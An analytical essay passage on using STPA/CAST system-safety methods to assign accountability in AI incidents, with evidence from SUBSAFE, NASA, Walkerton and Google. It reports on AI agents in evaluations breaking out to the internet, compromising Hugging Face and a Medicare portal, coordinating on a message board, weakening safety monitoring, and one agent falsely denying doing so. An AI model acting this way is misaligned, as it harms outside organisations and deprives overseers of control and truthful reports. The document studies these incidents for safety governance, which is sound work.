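|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Whom did the team have to tell? |
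| 27 June | On-call response staff | Advised that the evaluation did not have to stop, after responders linked an alert to it | Who could have stopped it? |
| 5–6 July | Security responders | Took a compromised internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials | Had they heard about the observations in May? |
| 5–6 July | Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents | Did not know about the message board or understand its significance | Who should have told them? |
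| 7 July | Not stated | Evaluations resumed | Who approved the restart, and on what evidence? |

The agents reached the internet again the next day. They compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July, and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

The on-call staff are the obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone. They had an alert two weeks before the breach, and with hindsight they gave bad advice. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that they "decided" the evaluation need not stop, whereas OpenAI wrote that they "advised" this. If they only advised, somebody else had the authority to stop the evaluation and is missing from the account. If their advice was in practice the decision, they may have had a responsibility that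 nobody had clearly given them.

Their advice may also have seemed reasonable. A cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to produce attacks, so an alert traced to the evaluation could easily have looked like a sign that the test was working as intended. This is a guess, and an investigator using CAST would have to ask them. The investigator would also ask whether they knew what the internal team had seen in May, because the alert would have looked much worse to someone who did.

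Several decisions further from the alarm are not attributed to any named role. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Somebody chose to run tasks that might have no solution and to let agents keep trying for a very long time, and somebody decided which safeguards to switch off. These choices probably influenced the outcome more than the advice on 27 June did, and a control structure would include the people who made them.

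OpenAI said that its report concentrated on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated why the models behaved as they did, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's key findings. Decisions by OpenAI's staff received less attention, although Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. That committee is a forum in Bovens's sense if it can question executives and impose consequences. Outsiders could only ask for information, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some matters remained undisclosed even after the reports came out.

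### Other agents that exceeded their permissions

Other companies had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the OpenAI case with incidents at Anthropic and Google. In three Anthropic cases, an outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the model's instructions described it as offline. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator. Google said the model stopped in all three cases.

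These accounts identify a developer and an evaluator, but do not specify which of them had to check that the environment was closed. A developer can reasonably expect a specialist firm to check its own equipment, and the firm can reasonably expect the developer to know what its model might do. Without an explicit agreement, each may assume the other has tested the connection.

Anthropic's experience also shows that an investigation depends on its records. The company reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions and disclosed three incidents in July. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because the review left out some sessions. Someone should therefore be responsible for proving that a review is complete, preferably someone who did not select the sessions.

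In the Australian case, investigators would need to explain the late warning as well as the breach. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026 and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Under CAST, the delay would count as a separate unsafe control action because the notification came too late. The reported facts identify two organisations but no roles within them, so investigators would have to find out who at OpenAI first recognised the breach, who had the duty to tell the Australian government, and whether the portal's operators could have noticed it themselves.

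By mid-October, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News then reported two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

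The employee who gave such an instruction could easily be blamed for careless wording because they are the nearest human, even though their feedback came partly from an agent that gave a false answer. Investigators would learn more by asking who allowed the agent to change the monitoring at all, and who would have noticed if it did. Axios reports that during the Hugging Face incident, agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Whoever is responsible for monitoring therefore needs the authority to prevent agents from accessing it.

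### Whether a map protects people or exposes them

A map of responsibilities could have protected OpenAI's on-call staff. It would have shown whether they had the authority to stop an evaluation, and whether anyone was supposed to pass them the observations from May. If either answer was no, it would be hard to present the breach as their personal failure. The map would also have listed alongside them the people who designed the evaluation and approved its restart.

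But the same map could make scapegoating quicker, because a manager who wants a culprit can choose the person already listed beside "stop unsafe evaluations". The company might also have used the map to give a junior employee a responsibility that only an executive could carry out. Raftari warns that a person listed on a form does not provide effective oversight if they cannot see what is happening, have no time to act or have no working means of stopping the system.

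A control structure gives the person at the bottom a defence because it records authority, feedback and the duties of those higher up, as well as that person's own duties. A list of names and duties alone mostly exposes people to blame, so a company should not circulate one without the rest of the structure. It should also let employees record that they cannot carry out a duty, and require their manager to reply. For example, an on-call engineer who had written in April that nobody had told her when she could stop an evaluation would be in a much stronger position if an incident in July were investigated.

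When the map was drawn also matters. If senior people draw it after an accident, the research that Leveson cites suggests that they will tend to attribute the accident to the workers. An STPA done beforehand is harder to bias in this way, because nobody knew then who would need an excuse. Investigators therefore have good reason to keep the old version unchanged and mark any corrections they make to it.

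### One record or two

A company might want to use a CAST report both to learn from an incident and to decide whom to discipline. Because the report lists unsafe control actions separately from their context, a disciplinary panel might be tempted to copy the first list and leave out the second. In the MIT slides' analysis of a 2006 crash, in which an airliner took off from the wrong runway, the crew's unsafe control actions include a 40-second conversation that broke cockpit rules. The context includes fatigue, an inaccurate airport diagram and a bankrupt airline that was demanding large wage cuts.

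The question "why did that seem reasonable?" only works if people can admit they were confused, tired or afraid of delaying a launch. If those answers can end their careers, employees will soon learn this and give guarded answers instead. The organisation will then lose the explanation of why people acted as they did, which CAST adds to an ordinary timeline.

Complete separation also has drawbacks. If investigators may never share anything, an executive who knowingly ignored warnings could use the learning process to avoid being held responsible. The people harmed would have good reason to distrust an inquiry whose investigators had promised to hold nobody to account.

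The most workable arrangement is probably to share some evidence and protect the rest. The safety investigation and any disciplinary process both need the control structure, the sequence of events and the original logs, none of which depends on anyone's confession. Interviews about people's reasoning should stay with the investigators, except where someone lied or destroyed evidence. A separate forum could then judge conduct from the shared material and question people itself, under rules that let them defend themselves. This would make some disciplinary cases harder to prove. A company also could not promise full confidentiality, since a court might still demand the interviews.

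### Four named owners

Raftari proposes that every high-risk evaluation should have four named owners:

- A programme owner at the developer, who is accountable for the evaluation.
- An environment owner at the evaluator, who is responsible for the place where it runs.
- A security lead, who checks that the agents cannot get out and has the authority to stop the test.
- An incident lead, who coordinates notification, preserves evidence and organises repairs.

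In a small team, one person may hold several of these roles. Before the test, the owners sign a record of its targets, tools, time limit, monitoring and stopping conditions. After an incident, the test may resume only once they have shown that the correction works.

This would have helped in the OpenAI case. On 27 June, the on-call staff would have known whom to call, and the security lead could have stopped the run. On 7 July, somebody would have had to approve and sign for the restart. In the Anthropic and Google cases, the environment owner would have been responsible for testing the internet connection. An incident lead would also have been responsible for the Australian government notification, which was late.

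The proposal appoints owners for each evaluation, but OpenAI's agents first misused the shared service during training runs in May. None of these owners is clearly responsible for a service that many training runs and evaluations use at once, although Raftari recognises that the case raises this question. A company would probably need a fifth owner for shared infrastructure, who must report what they see to every programme that relies on it. The security lead's two duties may also conflict, since someone who has certified that the agents cannot escape may be slow to believe that they have escaped. Letting the incident lead stop the test as well would reduce that risk.

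Raftari presents the framework as untested. A company could try it in drills by sending on-call staff a realistic alert and measuring how long it takes to reach a person who can stop the run. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI has already promised faster warnings, with staff alerted within 30 minutes. That should help with activity like the July intrusion, which went unnoticed for several days. It would have made less difference on 27 June, when staff received an alert but the evaluation continued.

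### What incident-reporting rules require

When a company investigates itself, outsiders depend on reporting rules to learn that anything happened. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, found that the existing rules did not reliably ensure disclosure. Californian officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

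GovAI makes seven recommendations. Reporting rules should cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Serious cases should have independent investigations. Developers should be able to trace actions to particular agents more reliably, and the rules should specify what data developers must preserve. Governments should pilot "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Finally, developers should have to plan repairs, and there should be a check that they carry them out and a way to share the lessons.

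The first recommendation would probably have made the most difference here. Agents had compromised an internal service by 27 June, two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face's servers. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, someone would have had to decide whether the compromise was one, and a regulator might have asked why the evaluation was still running. A company running thousands of tests might send a regulator thousands of minor reports, so the rule would need a threshold, such as an agent gaining access that its task did not allow.

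Safe harbour is an attempt to settle the argument between Leveson and Bovens at the level of companies. A developer gets some protection if it reports an incident early, but can still face penalties if it conceals one. This protection does not extend to the developer's staff. A developer could report promptly, avoid a penalty and then dismiss the on-call engineer to show that it took the incident seriously. A regulator could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that do not punish employees for honest reporting.

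GovAI's seven recommendations also do not include a description of who controlled what. Regulators could ask for one in every serious incident report. It would state, by job title instead of personal name, who could have stopped the system, what information reached them, and who approved any restart. For the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would then have had to fill in the row for 7 July.

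## What these methods have achieved in improving governance

Regulators would have a better reason to ask companies for control structures if such structures had already made other organisations safer. In the PHASE paper, Rismani and colleagues expect their method to help with AI governance because analysts in other fields have already used STPA to examine and improve governance. For this they cite only Leveson's 2004 article introducing STAMP. Leveson and Thomas say they developed STPA after that article, so it cannot contain evidence of what STPA achieved. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

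"Improving governance" could mean four things: analysts find gaps, such as a duty that nobody holds; the organisation adopts their recommendations; its people then work differently, with new powers or better information; or fewer people come to harm. Analysts can show that they found gaps by publishing a list of them, but to show that they prevented harm they need years of records and some idea of what would have happened otherwise.

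### Separated authority in the US Navy

SUBSAFE, a US Navy submarine safety programme, has one of the best safety records, although it began without STAMP. The Navy set it up within two months of the loss of the submarine USS Thresher, which sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not then bring the submarine to the surface. SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it to surface after flooding.

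In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson describes how SUBSAFE divides authority. Programme managers control the money and the schedule, but can choose only among designs that a separate technical authority finds acceptable. A third office checks that the work meets the requirements and asks for evidence such as test records. A manager who is running late therefore cannot decide alone to skip an inspection.

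Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines had already become safer before the SUBSAFE programme began. Only three of the 16 sank after the Second World War: one after battery explosions, one after a collision, and Thresher. Even at that rate, about one every six years, the Navy would have expected around ten more losses by now. SUBSAFE probably deserves much of the credit, although designs and training also improved.

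The programme started about 40 years before Leveson published STAMP, so its record is not evidence for STPA or CAST. The record does support the independent technical authority that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

NASA tried a similar arrangement after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for letting the same managers control the shuttle's schedule, costs and safety requirements, and pointed to SUBSAFE as a better model. It recommended an independent authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide every request to waive them. NASA created an Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior engineers called warrant holders.

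In 2005, Leveson and colleagues analysed the risks of this new arrangement, a study she describes in *Engineering a Safer World*. The study is probably the clearest case of using these methods on governance itself. The hazard was poor engineering and management decisions that could lead to an accident. The team derived requirements from this hazard, such as giving engineers a way to raise safety concerns, and then looked for the person responsible for each.

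It was unclear who was responsible for several requirements. Engineers could raise concerns with a warrant holder, but had nowhere to take concerns about one. The plans did not say who would train engineers and managers to use hazard analyses in their decisions. Some safety work had moved from the safety offices to engineering, and it was no longer clear who had to update the hazard analyses as designs changed.

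The team then asked how each responsibility could go wrong. The authority might approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make a good decision that had no effect. The team identified about 250 risks this way and sorted them by how soon NASA needed to deal with them.

A computer simulation also modelled how safety effort, schedule pressure and the authority's influence would affect one another under many different assumptions. In about three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk down for a long time. In the rest, it did well at first but then lost its influence, and risk rose quickly. The number of problems under investigation rose earlier than the number of waivers, which gave only a late warning. This is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it depends on how well the simulation represented NASA.

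NASA soon gave up the system of warrant holders, and it now divides technical authority among its engineering, safety and health organisations. It is hard to say how much the analysis contributed to these changes, because the investigation board had recommended an independent authority before Leveson's team started, and a new administrator took over in 2005 and reorganised much of the agency's management.

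The accident record is also inconclusive about whether safety improved. After the Columbia accident, the shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. It had suffered two fatal accidents in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely without any improvement.

### A water supply in Ontario

In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. The two brothers who ran the waterworks had not chlorinated the water properly and had falsified records, so they were the obvious people to blame. Leveson and colleagues used the outbreak to demonstrate an early form of CAST, asking why nobody above the brothers had prevented it.

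The analysis extends to the provincial government, which stopped testing towns' water in its own laboratories in 1996. Private laboratories took over, but no rule required them to report a bad result to the environment ministry or the health authority. The laboratory that detected the contamination told only the waterworks, whose manager concealed the result.

Ontario closed this gap later in 2000 by requiring laboratories to report bad results to the authorities, and it passed a Safe Drinking Water Act in 2002 after a public inquiry led by Justice Dennis O'Connor. The analysis by Leveson's team, which relied heavily on that inquiry, organises the evidence well and makes the missing feedback easy to see. But the inquiry had found the same gap without STAMP, and the government had already acted.

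### Missile defence and Google's outages

Two engineering cases provide better evidence that an organisation acted on an analysis. Leveson reports that an early STPA of the US missile defence system found so many ways the system could launch a missile by accident that the government delayed testing and deployment for six months to fix them. Delaying a military programme is expensive, so officials must have found the results convincing.

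The other case is Google, which used STPA to look for weaknesses in the reliability of its services. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months and found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Comparing an analysis with real incidents is a good test, and few of the other studies do it. But the estimate is still a judgement about what would have happened, and one of the pilot's two authors, John Thomas, co-wrote the STPA handbook.

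Google seems to have found the pilot persuasive. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024), by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, describes how the company's reliability engineers have adopted STAMP. This is only indirect evidence about governance, because the loss they want to prevent is an interruption of service and many of the remedies are changes to software.

| Case | Gaps found | Recommendations adopted | Organisation changed | Outcomes improved |
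|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE (began without STAMP) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very probably |
| NASA's technical authority | Yes | Unclear | Yes, but largely for other reasons | Too few flights to tell |
| Walkerton | Yes, mostly by the public inquiry | Yes, those of the inquiry | Yes, after the inquiry | No evidence that CAST contributed |
| US missile defence | Yes | Yes, fixes to the system | Unclear | Unknown |
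| Google | Yes | Probably | Yes, by its engineers' own account | Estimated, not measured |

The claim in the PHASE paper is therefore about half right. Analysts have used these methods to examine governance, at NASA and more recently in the Dutch studies of welfare software. It is much harder to find an organisation that improved its governance because of the analysis and had fewer accidents as a result.

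The effect of these methods on governance may always be hard to isolate. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, note that when the makers of medical devices and cars adopted safety engineering, regulation and company organisation were also changing. If accidents fall after all three change, nobody can easily tell which change was responsible.

### Comparisons with older methods

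The evidence that STPA finds more problems than older methods is stronger, although much of it comes from its developers. Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, often involving software or parts that had not failed. Some of the systems had been in a real accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found its cause. They also describe STPA as much cheaper.

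Independent studies are less favourable. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) had 21 students apply STPA, fault tree analysis and FMEA to a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found a wider range of software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. They rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

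Sulaman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a car collision-avoidance system and got similar results. The comparison on text-to-image models also found the two methods similar overall, although only STPA revealed faulty handovers between teams.

These results are compatible if STPA's advantage depends on the system. STPA examines relations between people, so it probably adds more in a company with four teams and a launch date than in one car's collision-avoidance system, which involves few people. None of these comparisons tested whether STPA is better at finding the person who should hold a duty, which is what matters most for accountability.

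### Agreement between analysts

If a company is going to hold people to the duties on a map of responsibilities, a second analyst should be able to produce roughly the same map. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics* (Hulme et al., 2022) evaluated STPA and two other systems-based methods by measuring how consistent analysts were when they repeated their own work and how closely their results matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no significant differences between them.

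PHASE analysis is not consistent enough for a list of duties that could affect someone's job. The same analyst might give an engineer a duty on one map and leave it off another drawn a month later. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' views affect the result, and that analysts can leave out social elements they would rather not deal with. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists. They also want an industry standard for judging the quality of a PHASE analysis, since none exists yet.

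Comparing different analysts' lists would help catch omissions, but it will not settle disagreements about who should hold a duty. In those cases, the people concerned need to see the map and have a chance to object before anyone relies on it.

### The cost of an analysis

The effort reported in published cases varies widely. Each stage of the text-to-image case took 10 to 12 hours, excluding interviews and workshops. For the insulin project, the lead analyst met regularly with two reinforcement learning specialists for more than half a year. If Google's two engineers each spent half their time on the pilot, it took about five months of one person's work. That effort is small compared with the harm from a major outage at Google, but it would be a considerable burden for a company with six engineers.

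Much of this time goes into finding out how the work is really done. An employee would do the analysis faster but could more easily overlook a problem that everyone in the organisation is used to.

### Using language models to do the analysis

Several research groups have tried to reduce the cost of STPA with language models. Hong and colleagues used one to list hazards cheaply, but people still had to decide which hazards mattered. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) go further towards automating the whole procedure. They consider the cost of STPA, rather than any lack of value, the main obstacle to its wider use.

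Once the model has proposed the losses, hazards and control structure, the program uses ordinary software to create a blank entry for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, so it does not rely on the model to be thorough. With four types of unsafe action, a structure with five controllers that each have four control actions would have 80 entries. The model must either fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies. The software then checks the results for vague constraints, unverified safety standards and missing statements of responsibility. For example, the instruction "the data should be checked" would fail because it leaves out who should check the data.

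Tetteh and colleagues tried the program with models from five companies on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. When the researchers repeated the test with four of the models, each usually produced a similar number. A company could therefore get a very different list by changing its model, even if each model seems consistent. A longer list is not necessarily better, since some entries may be trivial.

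Task-specific instructions also made the model's responses much safer. The researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, such as inventing a citation or leaving out a type of unsafe action. Without special instructions, the model handled 10% of them fully safely. With 21 principles written for hazard analysis, it handled 80% safely. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

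Automation of this kind suits the third step of STPA, which is repetitive and easy to leave unfinished. It helps less with the second step, because the model can use only the description of the organisation it is given. If a manager's description includes a weekly safety review that staff stopped holding in March, the model will probably assign duties to that review, so an analyst still has to check the description with staff.

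### What AI practitioners thought

Interviews by Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who work on AI would welcome some of this structure. In the summer of 2022, the team interviewed 30 people from six companies, mostly researchers, ethics advisers and managers. They explained STPA in about five minutes, using a new surgical technique as the example, and then discussed it for ten minutes. They did the same for FMEA, using a car tyre as the example.

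Many participants liked starting from losses and mapping how people and software affect one another. They also described several problems that a control structure is meant to reveal. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should check that a product's test data were representative. An ethics analyst said that a team assessing part of a system might have no power to act on its findings. A programme manager described teams that set their own standards without guidance and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

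Participants were less confident that their companies would use the method. Product teams were rewarded for launches, which ethical reviews could delay. One product manager thought that companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Participants expected STPA to need more training than FMEA, which resembled things they already did. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it, which was reasonable given the evidence from other fields.

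Participants also doubted that an analyst could set useful boundaries around a general-purpose model with thousands of uses. PHASE later partly addressed this by drawing the boundary around a process, such as preparing data or making one film.

These were first impressions. None of the participants was an expert in safety engineering, and there was too little time to discuss loss scenarios properly. The interviews therefore show why people might want to use STPA and what might stop them, but not how well they would use it.

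Rismani and colleagues tried PHASE in a classroom but give no figures for how many hazards the students found or how far they agreed. The course assignment also ended before students wrote safety requirements, the step where an analyst has to name who must act. In a future class, students could analyse a system that has had an accident without being told about it. The teacher could then count how many find the cause and assign the same person to prevent it.

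### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on making one team member responsible for safety, using AI agents rather than people. They gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of nine, with a project manager and eight programmers. They repeated the experiment with five of Anthropic's Claude models.

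In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14. The task therefore showed which goal the agents put first.

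Teams usually gave safety lower priority than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

Dividing the work seems to have caused much of this. When each programmer had one module, teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it was missing patients. Even when an agent noticed the problem, it was less likely to attempt a repair. Differences in testing, discovering the problem and attempting repairs accounted for 84% of the average gap. The programmers were following their instructions, much like the developers in the AI supply chain who worked only on their own module.

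Several obvious remedies failed to close the gap reliably. The researchers tried a group chat and various kinds of review, including safety-focused reviews. In one version, they told every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, and in another, to report any concern to the manager.

Naming a safety lead worked better. The manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system and let that programmer change any file. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, but it worked unevenly on two of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with the manager's written safety requirements, which raised the share by about 32 points.

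The document alone did not make agents test the program more, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious. The lead helped mainly by looking at the whole system and repairing it. In hazard-analysis terms, the document gave everyone a clearer goal, while the lead also had the means to observe and act.

The results were less clear in a second task, a program that recommended news articles. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest here, about 3 points, so a good result on one task did not reliably predict a good result on the next. Using the lead and document together was again the most reliable remedy, but it left one model about 8 points below the single agent. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams using one older model above the single agent's.

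Companies that run teams of agents should probably name a lead agent, give it authority over the whole job, write down the safety requirements, and then test the agents together. A person would still have to answer for the result.

The experiment is only suggestive for human organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea partly from research on people, including studies in which bystanders were less likely to help when others were present, and their result fits the view that responsibility shared by everybody is weak. But the agents had no bonuses, careers or fear of blame, and no executive could overrule the lead to meet a launch date. A human safety lead with the same formal powers might hesitate to use them. The researchers also tested only an arrangement that a hazard analysis might recommend, and did not carry out such an analysis.

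A company could run a similar trial with people. It could give half its product teams a named safety lead with the power to hold a release, remind the other half that safety is everyone's job, and count the safety requirements each team has not met at launch.

### Mistaking a finished analysis for a safe system

People may give even a good analysis too much weight. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC* that organisations can carry out risk management for its own sake, without reducing any risk. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for a model's performance.) They criticise "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", such as auditing and documenting models without considering how this leads to safety. Kroll and Smart also worked on the practitioner interviews, and their paper recommends system safety, so the warning comes from supporters of the approach.

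They mainly criticise practices that examine only the model, but STPA could become a ritual too. One of their examples is a healthcare model that chose which patients should receive extra care. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias, but they used past spending to represent medical need. Because less money is spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. An analyst using STPA could have listed bias as a hazard, made the developers responsible for it, and still missed the problem with using spending data.

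In another example, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX airliner. The subsystem worked differently in the airliner, Boeing did not tell the pilots about important differences, and fatal accidents followed. A company that reuses last year's hazard analysis for a new AI product could make the same mistake, especially if the product has different users but nearly the same software.

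Automated analysis may increase this risk because it produces long, tidy documents. Tetteh and colleagues try to prevent overconfidence by having their program reject words such as "complete" and "certification-ready" and require a statement of limitations. The program also will not email a report that contains errors unless an engineer records a reason. But these checks mostly concern the form of the analysis. For example, the requirement "the safety analyst must review every dataset within two days" would pass a check for a named role and a measurable limit, even if the analyst already had 40 datasets waiting.

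The warning is a good reason not to accept a completed STPA as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to skip the analysis. The healthcare developers were no more likely to notice their mistake without one, and a physician who reviewed each variable might well have questioned the use of spending. An organisation can keep checking its analyses against events, as Google did, and record how many of its incidents the analysts had foreseen.
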